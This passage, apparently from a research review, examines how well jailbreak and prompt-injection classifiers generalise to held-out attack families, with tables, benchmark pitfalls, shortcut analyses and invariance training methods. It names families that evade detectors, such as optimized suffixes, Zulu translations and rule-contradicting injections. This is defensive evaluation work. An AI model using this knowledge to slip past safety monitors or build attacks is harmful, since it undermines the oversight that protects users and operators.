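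Tuning on the held-out family invalidates the test for two reasons. An operator who meets a new family has no labelled examples of it to tune on. And picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when no setting is better than another. Suppose 20 settings each catch 60% of attacks on average, and each one's TPR varies independently from family to family with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The best score on a given family will then average about 79%. Such tuning can also change which method appears best. In DomainBed, it moved one invariance method from one percentage point below ordinary training to slightly above it.

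Milder versions of the mistake are common enough to watch for. For several models, Fomin chose which layer to read by its accuracy on the held-out datasets, so the losses reported for those models are, if anything, slightly too small. Choosing a threshold because it gives good results on the held-out family is the same mistake.

### Where benchmarks go wrong

When every prompt in a dataset has the same label, a classifier can succeed by recognising the dataset. This could happen in Fomin's collection, where a classifier trained to name a prompt's source was right 96.6% of the time. A good check, used by Kisielewicz and colleagues, is to train a control classifier that cannot see the attack. The benchmark they started with sent every attack in the same bare request, and a control that saw only the format reached an AUROC of 1.000. After they inserted the attack payloads into real requests,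 the control's AUROC was 0.496, no better than guessing.

They also took a set of newer requests and replaced the attack in each with a legitimate value. Jev, a commercial model that does well on held-out attacks, still flagged 37% of these harmless requests, so it was reacting partly to the shape of the request. Single words can also reveal the label. On several public safety datasets, Wu and Wei found that probes came close to their maximum AUROC with only 32 labelled examples.

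Attack families that come from one pipeline are less varied than their number suggests. Of the twelve families that Tehabsim and colleagues used, two have a second language model refine the request, two add suffixes, and three use the same persuasion method but differ in the model that wrote them. Counting each strategy once leaves about eight families. If a classifier detects every family tested, the upper bound on the share of families it would miss is 31% with eight families, compared with 22% with twelve.

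The prompts within a family can also be near-copies. Piet and colleagues made 1,200 prompts by pairing 24 optimized suffixes with 50 payloads. If prompts with the same suffix tend to be caught or missed together, a measured TPR of 50% has a standard error of about 10 points, rather than the 1.4 points that 1,200 independent prompts would give. King and colleagues account for this similarity by resampling whole groups of related sessions when they compute uncertainty.

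When a fine-tuned classifier or a probe is tested on a held-out family, the language model it is built on may already have been trained on those attacks, or even have learned to refuse them, because most published jailbreaks have been online for a while. The classifier would not have that advantage against a truly new attack. Testing on attacks published after the model's release would address this, but few are available at first. Kisielewicz and colleagues had nine such attacks for one model, Jev, and five for another, Clef. Jev flagged all nine and Clef flagged four. Flagging nine out of nine is still compatible with missing 28% of such attacks.

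An average across families hides the worst result. A classifier that catches 95% of attacks in eleven families and none in the twelfth still has an average TPR of 87%. When results are averaged over datasets, easy harmless datasets also pull the average loss toward zero, as Fomin points out, because every test gives nearly perfect scores on them.

Even excellent results on a few held-out families leave most of the uncertainty about performance on new ones. The detector for hidden-instruction theft caught an average of 99.98% of attacks across its held-out families, but there were only four. Even if those four were independent draws, the detector might still miss up to 53% of families.

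The last pitfall is disputed labels. Many studies count a jailbreak only if it worked, and use another program to judge this. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six such evaluators with human judgements on two datasets. On the first, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, ranged from 81.2% for JailbreakBench to 92.5% for JADES, which splits each harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answers. The human labels are also open to dispute, as the three annotators on the first dataset reached an agreement of 0.823, where 1 is perfect. Each dataset came from the developers of one of the evaluators, although JADES did best on the other team's data as well as its own.

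The choice of evaluator can change the measured attack success rate. *JailMeter* (2026) tested a prompted judge from the HarmBench benchmark on 330 responses, 73 of which humans had labeled as successful jailbreaks. The judge was 79.7% accurate, but labeling every response a failure would have been 77.9% accurate. The judge's reported precision and recall imply that it counted about 112 successes, a rate of 34%, compared with 22% under the human labels.

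Detection rates also depend on whether failed jailbreak attempts are counted. One monitor built by Piet and colleagues caught 81.5% of all attempts, but 95.9% of those that produced a harmful answer. Jailbreaks mislabeled as harmless matter even more when the target FPR is low. The same researchers found 54 jailbreaks in the real-user data that supplied their 19,650 harmless prompts. If they had left those jailbreaks in, a perfect detector would have shown an FPR of 0.27%, nearly three times their target of 0.1%.

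### Twelve families at a fixed false-positive rate

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim and colleagues) shows that a detector can score well and still work poorly as a filter. It tests four detectors that use a model's internals, on four chat models of 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2, Llama-3, Mistral and Vicuna.

MTK compares a prompt's activations with those of 800 harmless and 800 harmful reference prompts. The study also trains a linear probe on the same 1,600 prompts. GradSafe compares the prompt's gradients, the directions in which training on it would adjust the model's weights, with those of a few safe and unsafe examples. HiddenDetect checks for internal signs that the model is about to refuse. A baseline uses perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, computed over short stretches of the prompt. The reference prompts are ordinary instructions and plain harmful requests, so the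 jailbreak families were new to MTK and the probe.

The table gives the range across the four models. The first results column shows the actual FPR on ToxicChat (prompts from real users) when thresholds are set for a 5% FPR on Dolly (curated instructions). The last two columns use thresholds set on ToxicChat.

| Detector | Actual FPR, 5% intended | Mean AUROC | Mean TPR, 5% budget | Mean TPR, 1% budget |
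|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 0.912–0.962 | 55.4–74.2% | 12.5–36.9% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 0.881–0.950 | 40.3–70.5% | 18.8–41.6% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 0.786–0.947 | 35.0–69.7% | 17.8–22.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 0.591–0.930 | 8.5–52.9% | 0.8–26.8% |
| Perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 0.521–0.595 | 12.1–25.2% | 8.5–17.1% |

These figures don't allow a fair ranking of the detectors, because the researchers had to adapt GradSafe to three of the models and HiddenDetect to all four, but the overall pattern is clear enough. Thresholds set on curated prompts also gave a higher FPR than intended on a second collection of real-user prompts, in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Because each threshold was based on only 200 Dolly prompts, chance could explain an FPR of up to about 9%, but most of the figures are higher. Setting MTK's threshold with the same number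 of ToxicChat prompts lowered its FPR, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number.

With thresholds that did stay within a 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average. A reader could not infer such low detection rates from AUROCs above 0.9.

Detectors catch some families far less often than the averages suggest. MTK's mean TPR of 74.2% on Llama-3 includes a TPR of 0.2% for SAA, a family that adds an optimized suffix. SAA was also the family in the earlier Llama-2 example, with a TPR of 11.4% despite an AUROC of 0.942. Its scores sit in a narrow band just below the threshold. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts instead followed two bell curves of equal width, that AUROC would imply a TPR of about 72% at a 5% FPR. Across the study, 11 of the 16 pairs of internal detector and model had at least one sizeable family with an AUROC of 0.85 or more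 and a TPR below 20%. Nine pairs still did when SAA was excluded, mostly because of prompts translated into Zulu.

Changing the threshold cannot fix every detector. HiddenDetect on Llama-3 had an AUROC of 0.090 on SAA, so the attacks scored below harmless prompts in 91% of comparisons. Perplexity, the crudest method and the worst on average, caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models at the 1% budget, presumably because optimized suffixes are very unlike normal text. A filter could sensibly combine perplexity with an internal detector.

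MTK shows why a family can slip through. At each layer, it sorts the reference prompts by distance from the new prompt and takes the average position of the k nearest harmless ones:

r = (k + 1)/2 + (1/k) Σ mⱼ

Here mⱼ is the number of harmful references that come before the j-th nearest harmless one. If k is 3 and the nearest harmless references are in positions 1, 2 and 5, then the m values are 0, 0 and 2, and r is 2.67. MTK then flags prompts whose sequence of r values across layers is unusual for a harmless prompt. On three of the models, SAA prompts had fewer harmful references near the top of the ranking than harmless prompts did, so they looked more harmless by this measure.

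The outcome therefore depends on which reference prompts are in the set. When the prompts were redrawn at random with everything else fixed, MTK's TPR for SAA on Mistral ranged from 0% to 100%. Out of about 50 random seeds, those in MTK's public release rank second by mean AUROC on Llama-2 and first on the other three models. Tehabsim and colleagues draw no conclusion about why, but arbitrary seeds would rank this high about once in three million tries, so the published scores are probably not typical of the method.

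To test the effect of references directly, they replaced 200 of the 800 harmful references with either ordinary harmful prompts or SAA-like prompts that did not overlap with the test set. They then refitted the detector and reset the threshold for a 5% FPR.

| Model | SAA, ordinary references | SAA, SAA-like references | Other 11 families, ordinary references | Other 11 families, SAA-like references |
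|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the SAA-like references solved the SAA problem but lowered scores elsewhere by six or seven points. On Llama-2 they lowered nothing, and on Mistral they made scores much worse without helping with SAA. A detector patched against one family therefore needs to be tested again on all the others. Reference prompts also have to count as training data in a leave-one-domain-out test, because even a few SAA examples among them make SAA a known family.

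The study is limited by its small, fairly old models and by having fewer than 50 prompts in some families. Tehabsim and colleagues also count attack prompts rather than harmful answers, because only 3 of 40 answers that HarmBench's evaluator marked as harmful met their stricter standard. They measured each FPR on about 500 harmless prompts, where a rate of 1% means five false alarms and a 95% interval from roughly 0.3% to 2.3%. Estimating an FPR with a standard error of a tenth of its value takes about 100/FPR harmless prompts, which is 10,000 for a rate of 1% and 200,000 for the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported on live traffic.

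### What a credible test must report

- What the researchers held out, how they assigned prompts to families, and how they dealt with near-duplicates and recurring payloads.
- The sources of the harmless prompts for training, for the threshold and for the test.
- The rule for choosing settings, with confirmation that the held-out family played no part in it.
- The TPR for every family, including the worst, at a stated FPR budget. AUROC can go beside it.
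- The actual FPR on real users' prompts from an unfamiliar source, and the number of prompts behind it.
- The TPR on the same attacks for a classifier that did train on the family.
- The spread across training runs and reference sets, with uncertainty computed over groups of related prompts.
- The score of a control that sees only format, and the FPR on harmless requests inside jailbreak wrappers.
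- The release date of the underlying model and the publication dates of the attacks.
- Whether a failed jailbreak counts as an attack, and who or what decided that it failed.

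## How much do classifiers lose when a family or dataset is held out, and why?

Published results range from almost no loss to nearly total loss. One fine-tuned classifier caught every attack from two jailbreak patterns absent from its training data, while an activation probe flagged harmful requests from a new dataset less often than it flagged harmless instructions. Much of this variation comes from how much the held-out data still resembled the training data, and from classifiers that learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack.

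### Tests that found little loss

Hawkins and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a text model with only 110 million parameters. When they split their data at random, it missed an average of 1.7% of jailbreaks over 30 training runs. It did nearly as well on patterns they had removed from training.

| Pattern held out | Attacks missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 4% | 0.99 |
| Posing as a superior model | 0% | 1.00 |
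| Invoking administrator access | 0% | 1.00 |
| Simulated jailbreaking | 4% | 0.99 |
| Ethical appeal | 8% | 0.99 |

Role-play is the most common pattern, so holding it out leaves the least training data, which may explain the 4%. The next three patterns are related in that they all claim special status for the model. Ethical appeal, which gives the model a moral argument for breaking its rules, resembles the others least and had the highest miss rate. That fits the prediction that losses grow with distance from the nearest known family.

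The evidence is thin, though. Hawkins and colleagues had only 10 hand-labelled ethical appeals and 22 prompts that invoke administrator access. They labelled the rest of the collection with BERT classifiers that were a little over 80% accurate, so some attacks of the "removed" pattern probably stayed in the training data under another label. The test sets may also be small. If the 8% came from two misses in 25 prompts, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from 1% to 26%.

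The jailbreaks also share a vocabulary. A classifier that used only word frequencies caught 95.7% of them in the random-split test. Common words include "OpenAI", "ethical" and "DAN", the name of a well-known role-play persona. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that mentions of the model's developer and its rules could be a warning sign. Such mentions would help a classifier across all five patterns, but not with an encoded request or an optimized suffix. The study left out non-English prompts and random-looking strings.

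The prompt-theft detector in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* lost even less, catching between 99.90% and 100% of attacks in each of its four held-out families. But it analyzes a whole session instead of a single prompt. The system converts each message into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and links the message to the most similar earlier one if the two are close enough. Once a group has 30 linked messages and unusually high total similarity, a neural network classifies it using only the pattern and strength of the links, not the words in the messages.

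The attacks in all four families work through many related attempts at the same goal, so a new family gives this network much the same input as the old ones. This pattern is a sensible feature to rely on because anyone who extracts hidden instructions by trial and error will tend to produce it, though an attacker who succeeds with one message will not. The part of the system that reads messages one at a time, as most safety classifiers do, caught only 69% of attacks. The detector's false positive rate reached 3.4% when the researchers mixed attacks with WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.

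### Tests that found a large loss

Fomin, of the security company Zenity, assembled 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts include plain harmful requests, jailbreaks, attempts to extract a secret password, and prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker plants in an email, document or tool output so that the model follows them instead of the user's. The classifier is a linear probe that reads the model's last layer at the final token of the user's message. Two of the datasets share a format and a goal, so Fomin merged them and held out each of the resulting 17 datasets in turn.

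On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC was 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, but 0.912 when the test dataset was left out of training. The chance that a random harmless prompt outscores a random attack rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. The held-out AUROC was 0.920 on Gemma-3-27B, 0.845 on Qwen-3.5-4B and 0.829 on Qwen-3.5-2B, although all of them exceeded 0.99 in cross-validation. Fomin puts the drops from cross-validation at 8.0 to 16.5 points. A bigger model did not reliably help, since a partial run on Llama-3.3-70B gave 0.910. A more flexible classifier did not help either, since a small neural network on the Llama-3.1-8B activations reached only 0.841.

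These AUROCs pool scores from 17 probes, one for each held-out dataset, so they compare attacks scored by one probe with harmless prompts scored by another. If one probe gives higher scores than the rest, the pooled AUROC falls even when every probe ranks its own prompts well. This probably accounts for some of the gap, because the best threshold varied from 0.01 to 0.73 between datasets. An operator would still face this problem, because they have to set a deployed classifier's threshold before seeing the next dataset.

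Six datasets come with official test sets, which allow a comparison of accuracy with and without training on the same source.

| Dataset | Content | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | Jailbreaks and injections, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | Jailbreaks and role-play, 60% harmless | 95.8% | 77.8% |
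| Enron | Ordinary emails, all harmless | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | Injections, 63% harmless | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | Injections, 70% harmless | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The two columns use different samples of each dataset, so small differences mean little. The losses range from 1.2 to 25.4 points and have no single explanation. SafeGuard was easy even when held out. Deepset is hard even for a probe trained on it, so its low held-out score is weak evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity. The Enron loss consists entirely of false alarms, with the FPR on these emails rising from 0.8% to 17.4%. A test that held out only attacks would not detect this failure.

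The remaining datasets have only held-out scores, and these vary even more. The probe caught 98.9% of InjecAgent, which plants instructions in the output of tools, and 90.8% of AdvBench, but only 42.8% of HarmBench. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain harmful requests without a jailbreak, so the type of attack does not explain the 48-point difference. Results also depend heavily on the model. A probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none of the InjecAgent attacks. Reading Llama-3.1-8B at a slightly later token raised detection on HarmBench from 43% to 65% but lowered it on LLMail, a set of email injections, from 71% to 29%.

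High scores can also be misleading. InjecAgent's prompts contain tool definitions and outputs, but none of the harmless datasets consists of conversations with tools. Without harmless tool conversations to test for false alarms, the benchmark cannot show whether the probe recognised planted instructions or treated an unfamiliar format as suspicious.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found larger losses with much narrower training data. They used seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters and trained each probe on one harmful dataset and Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new prompts from the same datasets, but 79% to 95% accurate on Dolly, another set of ordinary instructions. They caught 0% to 43% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench.

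The worst probes scored below chance. On Llama-3.1-70B, a probe trained on the ForbiddenQuestions dataset flagged 5.4% of Dolly's harmless prompts but only 0.4% of AdvBench's harmful ones. Most ForbiddenQuestions prompts are questions, whereas most AdvBench and Alpaca prompts are commands, so the probe may well have learned to flag questions and not commands.

Fomin and Wang et al. both trained probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, so their HarmBench results are roughly comparable. The probe trained on 16 datasets detected 42.8% of HarmBench requests, while the two trained on a single harmful dataset each detected 7.5% and 29.0%. The 16 datasets included AdvBench, which contains requests similar to those in HarmBench.

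### Why the results differ

Related attacks in the training data make a held-out test easier only if what the classifier learns from them also helps it detect the held-out attacks, and a shared attack strategy doesn't guarantee that. When Fomin held out whole categories instead of single datasets, overall accuracy fell by a further 2.6 points and AUROC by 2.8. The largest loss was on plain harmful requests, whose two datasets, AdvBench and HarmBench, lie close together in the model's activations. For prompt injections, the extra loss was under a point, and detection of LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other injection datasets were also removed from training.

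The related patterns that Hawkins and colleagues tested shared a strategy, and about 95% of the jailbreaks and all the harmless prompts also came from the same collection. A held-out pattern therefore still shared its source, period and much of its wording with the training data. Because the harmless prompts used for training and testing also shared a source, the test was unlikely to reveal false alarms like those that Enron produced.

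In *AlignSentinel*, Jia, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a detector that lost almost no accuracy on new topics but sometimes lost some on a new benchmark. It uses a model's attention, which measures how strongly the model connects different parts of its input, to detect whether an instruction conflicts with one of higher priority. They generated a benchmark with GPT-4o covering eight areas of use, such as coding and shopping. After training on four areas, the version for the Qwen3-8B model missed none of the direct attacks in the other four, and its FPR was at most 1%. They then trained on all eight areas and tested on IHEval, a benchmark by other researchers. On its closest equivalent to direct attacks, the two variants of the detector missed 14% and 4% of attacks, with FPRs of 8% and 3%. Neither variant made a mistake on IHEval's tool-use examples.

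The choice of harmless prompts can hide a loss too. When each harmless dataset was held out, Fomin's probe flagged 0.4% of Dolly, 2.0% of OpenOrca, 7.6% of a set of diverse user prompts and 17.4% of Enron. Someone who tested only on Dolly would conclude that false alarms were not a problem. Setting the threshold on easy harmless prompts can also inflate detection rates, as in the earlier Llama-2 result from Tehabsim and colleagues. On their other three models, setting it on real users' prompts instead of Dolly lowered the linear probe's average detection rate by 20 to 36 points.

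Finally, a new dataset can define the label differently. For instance, Deepset labels some requests for politically biased answers as attacks, but there would be no reason to do so in a dataset about dangerous chemistry. This disagreement raises λ in the bound by Ben-David and colleagues. More varied training data would not remove the disagreement, but an operator with one consistent policy would avoid this part of the loss.

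Hawkins and colleagues' 0% to 8% miss rates are therefore probably too optimistic for a really new strategy, since so much else stayed the same. The losses in Fomin's test are more realistic for an operator who faces new sources of text. But those losses also reflect differences in format, labels and collection methods, and the published results do not separate these from the effect of unfamiliar attacks.

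### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Every prompt in the Mosscap dataset follows the same system message, which tells the model to protect a secret password. A probe trained on Mosscap can label the whole dataset correctly by detecting that message, regardless of what the user wrote. When Mosscap is held out, the probe can't use this shortcut because it hasn't learned to associate the message with attacks.

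Most datasets have some such signature, which is why Fomin's source classifier reached 96.6% accuracy, when guessing would give 5.6%. A safety probe might still ignore this information, so Fomin found the 16 directions in the activations that best identify datasets and measured how much of the safety probe's weight lies along them. These directions contain 9.2% of the weight, whereas 16 random directions in the 4,096-dimensional activations would contain about 0.4%. The probe therefore seems to use some of the same information.

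Individual shortcuts are easier to find after translating the activations into more readable features. A sparse autoencoder is a model that rewrites activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, in the hope that each stands for one concept. The one for Llama-3.1-8B has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active on a typical token. Fomin trained a classifier on these features and asked whether each feature's weight survives the removal of any single dataset. The retention of feature j is

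rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here wⱼ is the feature's weight when the classifier is trained on all datasets, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight when dataset i is left out. Suppose the weight is 2.00 with all datasets, 1.90 without dataset A, 2.10 without dataset B and 0.06 without dataset C. The ratios are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.03, so the retention is 0.03. One real feature had this retention because nearly all its weight depended on the Jayavibhav dataset.

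Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Among the 50 features with the largest weights in each model, 14 (28%) were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 (44%) on Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cutoff, and on Llama it rises from 14% with a cutoff of 0.3 to 56% with 0.7. Eight of the 14 Llama shortcuts were not much more common in attacks than in harmless prompts, so comparing frequencies would have raised doubts about them. The other six were at least 1.5 times as common in attacks, and would have looked like good evidence of an attack.

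Low retention is better read as a sign that a feature depends on one source than as proof that it is spurious. Six of the shortcuts depend on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attacks. Even a feature that correctly detects requests for a password would lose its weight without Mosscap, because the training data would contain few examples where it helps. Dependence on one source still matters, because an operator has no other evidence that such a feature works elsewhere.

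Removing the identified shortcuts barely changed average AUROC on held-out mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. It rose 2.8 points on Deepset and fell 2.4 on Jayavibhav. Fomin thinks that other features compensate, and so does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap. This seems right, because if information about the source is spread over thousands of features, deleting a handful leaves most of it in place. But one would also expect this result if much of the gap came from unfamiliar attacks or inconsistent labels. None of the seven standard remedies Fomin tried closed the gap either.

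Another study gives more direct evidence that a few odd prompts can affect a detector. Tehabsim and colleagues found three prompts with formatting errors among the 800 harmful references that the detector MTK used with Llama-2. In the model's activations, these prompts often lay close to prompts with optimized suffixes. Across 50 random draws of references, MTK's AUROC on the suffix family tended to be higher when the draw contained more of the malformed prompts (rank correlation 0.83). Replacing them with ordinary harmful prompts lowered the AUROC, while replacing ordinary references had much less effect. The errors mainly changed how MTK ranked the prompts and were not the main reason it missed the family at a 5% FPR.

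To test the role of sentence structure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request with something innocent while keeping the structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Their probes separated the original requests from ordinary instructions with at least 98.6% accuracy, but they also flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless rewrites. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the rewrites to change their structure as well, the probes correctly accepted 83% to 100% of them.

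This is stronger evidence than the source classifier, because the probes still flag the text after the harmful content is removed. But the paraphrases changed more than sentence form. A language model wrote them, and a language model also wrote Alpaca, the harmless training set for these probes, so the probes may have classified some paraphrases as harmless because the style was familiar. That would be another shortcut, this time one that leads the probes to label text harmless.

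Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which add up the evidence from each word or short phrase in a prompt. When training and test prompts came from the same datasets, these classifiers reached between 84% and 100% accuracy, and usually more than 95%. The probes may have learned something deeper than word counts, but their accuracy on this test isn't evidence of that, because word counts alone are nearly enough to solve it.

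### Trigger words and false alarms

Some words are so common in attacks that a classifier flags them in any context. The XSTest prompt set includes safe questions that use alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged between 40% and 80% of these safe questions.

In *InjecGuard*, Li and Liu (2024) built NotInject, a test of this problem for prompt-injection detectors. They ranked words by frequency in attacks and in harmless prompts, and kept those that ranked much higher in attacks. A language model and three people with security expertise removed words with no real connection to attacks. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 339 harmless sentences, each with one to three of the remaining words. The test contains no attacks, so every flag is a false alarm.

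| Classifier | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | NotInject flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 73.2% | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 65.4% | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4.8% | 0.3% | 28.3% |
| InjecGuard | 14.3% | 12.7% | 77.4% |

PromptGuard, Deepset and Fmops had the highest false positive rates on harmless prompts containing trigger words, but they also flagged about two thirds or more of ordinary harmless prompts, so their results are weaker evidence of a shortcut. ProtectAI v2 is a better example, because trigger words roughly tripled its false positive rate. It labelled a harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code as an attack, with most of its attention on the word "ignore". Llama Guard 3 avoided the problem almost entirely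 but missed most of the attacks, which is not too surprising for a general safety classifier rather than a specialised injection detector.

Li and Liu's training of their own classifier, InjecGuard, shows how the shortcut arises. A first version wrongly flagged 24.8% of NotInject and caught 70.2% of attacks. They then added a small number of attacks in 17 formats, such as emails, tables and code. This raised detection to 76.0%, but also raised false alarms on NotInject to 35.7%. The added attacks had no harmless counterparts, so they probably strengthened the link between typical attack words and the "attack" label.

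To weaken this link, Li and Liu ran the classifier on every token in the model's vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so any token it flagged was evidence of bias. They had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless sentences containing the flagged tokens, then retrained the classifier from scratch with these sentences included. False alarms on NotInject fell to 12.7%, and detection rose slightly to 77.4%. Continuing to train the existing classifier on the new sentences left false alarms at 31.9%, so the association was hard to remove once it had formed.

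This experiment changed the harmless training data but not the attacks, so it is good evidence that the missing harmless examples caused many of the false alarms. The size of the improvement is less certain because the same language model wrote both the new training sentences and NotInject, in the same one-, two- and three-word format, making the test closer to the training data than real traffic would be. The words also carry some real information about attacks. When Li and Liu instead used an existing method that discourages reliance on shortcuts, false alarms fell to 13.3%, but detection also fell by 10 points.

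*CAPTURE* (2025) later made such tests more varied by placing trigger words in harmless requests that fit a particular application, such as one about films or stocks. Several newer classifiers do well on NotInject itself. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports that the Granite classifier flagged 1.8% of sentences with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Qwen3Guard went from 0% to 3.5% and WildGuard from 0.9% to 2.7%, while LLaDA-Guard, which the paper introduces, flagged none. With 113 sentences at each level, Granite's 10.6% is 12 sentences and WildGuard's 2.7% is three, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. NotInject has also been public since 2024, so its sentences or close copies may be in training data.

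A detector can also mistake a whole type of sentence for an attack. Jia and colleagues point out that most injection benchmarks contrast malicious instructions with harmless text that contains no instructions, so a detector can score well by flagging any instruction. In real use, harmless text can contain instructions too. For example, a grammar tool might return advice such as "use active voice for clarity". When their benchmark included harmless instructions like this, the detector DataSentinel had an FPR between 18% and 66% on direct attacks, depending on the area of use, and still missed between 31% and 73% of the attacks. Prompt Guard 2, the successor to the PromptGuard model in the table, flagged at most 1% of the harmless inputs but missed at least 95% of the attacks. Many of those attacks contradict a rule set by the developer without using the wording of a typical jailbreak, so a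 detector that looks for such wording tends to miss them.

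## Do training methods that seek invariance across families help?

Invariance methods are meant to keep a classifier from relying on shortcuts by comparing the training families. If a feature's link to the label differs between role-play prompts and encoded prompts, it may well differ again in the next family, so the classifier should rely on features with a more stable link. This can work when the known families differ in ways that expose the shortcuts. In most tests, though, these methods have done little or no better than well-tuned ordinary training, and their clearest success was against attacks on image classifiers, not jailbreaks.

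### An example with two features

Suppose a classifier must rely on one of two features. The content feature reflects what a prompt asks for, and it labels 80% of prompts correctly in every family. The preamble feature reflects whether a prompt opens with a long block of instructions, as many jailbreaks do. It labels 95% of prompts correctly in one training family and 90% in another, but only 20% in a new family, because attackers there omit the preamble and ordinary users have begun to write similar preambles. Half of the prompts in each family are attacks, and each feature mislabels attacks and harmless prompts at the same rate.

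| Feature | Error, family 1 | Error, family 2 | Error, new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Preamble | 5% | 10% | 80% |

Ordinary training minimizes the mean error on the two training families, which is 7.5% for a classifier that relies on the preamble and 20% for one that relies on content. It therefore produces the preamble classifier, which gets 80% of the new family wrong.

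The five methods below all use the family labels. In the formulas, Rₑ is the classifier's risk, or average loss, in family e. In the example, Rₑ is the error rate.

### Group DRO and risk extrapolation

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the loss in the worst training family:

minimize maxₑ Rₑ

In the version of group DRO that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested, each training step multiplies a family's weight by a factor that grows with that family's loss, so training concentrates on the families the classifier handles worst. Group DRO also favors the preamble, because the preamble's worst error is 10% and content's is 20%.

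*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2020) explains that group DRO's objective is equivalent to minimizing the worst loss over all mixtures of the training families. Group DRO therefore protects an operator whose attackers switch from mostly role-play to mostly encoding, but it gives no protection against a family that isn't a mixture of known ones.

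Krueger and colleagues propose risk extrapolation (REx) to cover larger shifts. Its simpler form adds a penalty on the variance of the risks:

minimize mean(Rₑ) + β · variance(Rₑ)

Content has the same error in both training families, so the variance of its error is zero and its score is 0.20 for any β. The preamble's errors are each 0.025 from their mean, so their variance is 0.025² = 0.000625 and its score is 0.075 + 0.000625β. The two scores are equal at β = 200.

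| Method | Score of content | Score of preamble | Feature picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.200 | 0.075 | Preamble |
| Group DRO | 0.200 | 0.100 | Preamble |
| REx, β = 100 | 0.200 | 0.138 | Preamble |
| REx, β = 300 | 0.200 | 0.263 | Content |

The threshold of 200 is specific to this example, and it would change if the loss were something other than the error rate.

The name comes from another form of the method, which minimizes the worst loss over extrapolations. These are the combinations with some negative weights that Rosenfeld and colleagues analyzed. With a weight of 3 on family 2 and −2 on family 1, the preamble's error is 3 × 10% − 2 × 5% = 20%, the same as content's. If the method allows more extreme weights than these, it selects content. The new family is much further out, at weights of 15 and −14, but content's error is 20% at every weighting, so a classifier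 trained for a mild extrapolation does no worse on the severe one.

Switching from the preamble to content raises the error on known families from 7.5% to 20%. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that REx may increase the loss in the easiest domains, and argue that this can be necessary for doing well on new ones. Whether the switch is worthwhile depends on how often the preamble fails. If the preamble still has an error of 7.5% in most new families and 80% in the rest, content has a lower average error only when the preamble fails in more than about 17% of new families.

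REx also can't separate differences in error caused by a shortcut from those caused by one family being harder. Suppose the content feature is always right when the classifier can read the request, and right half the time when it can't. If 90% of requests are readable in one family and 60% in another, because the second family uses more encoding, the error rates are 5% and 20%. The mean is 12.5% and the variance is 0.0056, both higher than the preamble's, so REx would favor the preamble at any β.

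Sampling noise causes a similar problem for small families. With 100 prompts from each family, chance differences would give the content feature an average measured variance of 0.0008, which is more than the preamble's true variance. Chance would also raise the preamble's measured variance, so the penalty would have little difference between the two features to act on. This matters for jailbreaks because some families are tiny, like the ethical appeals that Hawkins and colleagues held out.

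### Invariant risk minimization

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) splits the classifier into φ, which turns a prompt into features, and w, which turns those features into a prediction. It trains φ to produce features for which the same w is best in every training family.

The preamble feature violates this condition. A prompt with the preamble has a 95% chance of being an attack in family 1 and a 90% chance in family 2, so no single level of confidence is right for both. The content feature satisfies the condition, because a prompt that looks harmful has an 80% chance of being an attack in either family. IRM would also accept the partly readable content feature that REx rejects, because a readable request indicates an attack equally strongly in both families, even though one family has fewer readable requests. Krueger and colleagues agree that IRM has an advantage over REx when some domains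 are inherently harder.

The exact condition makes for a very difficult optimization problem. In practice, training uses a penalty instead:

minimize mean( Rₑ(w, φ) + λ · ‖∇Rₑ‖² )

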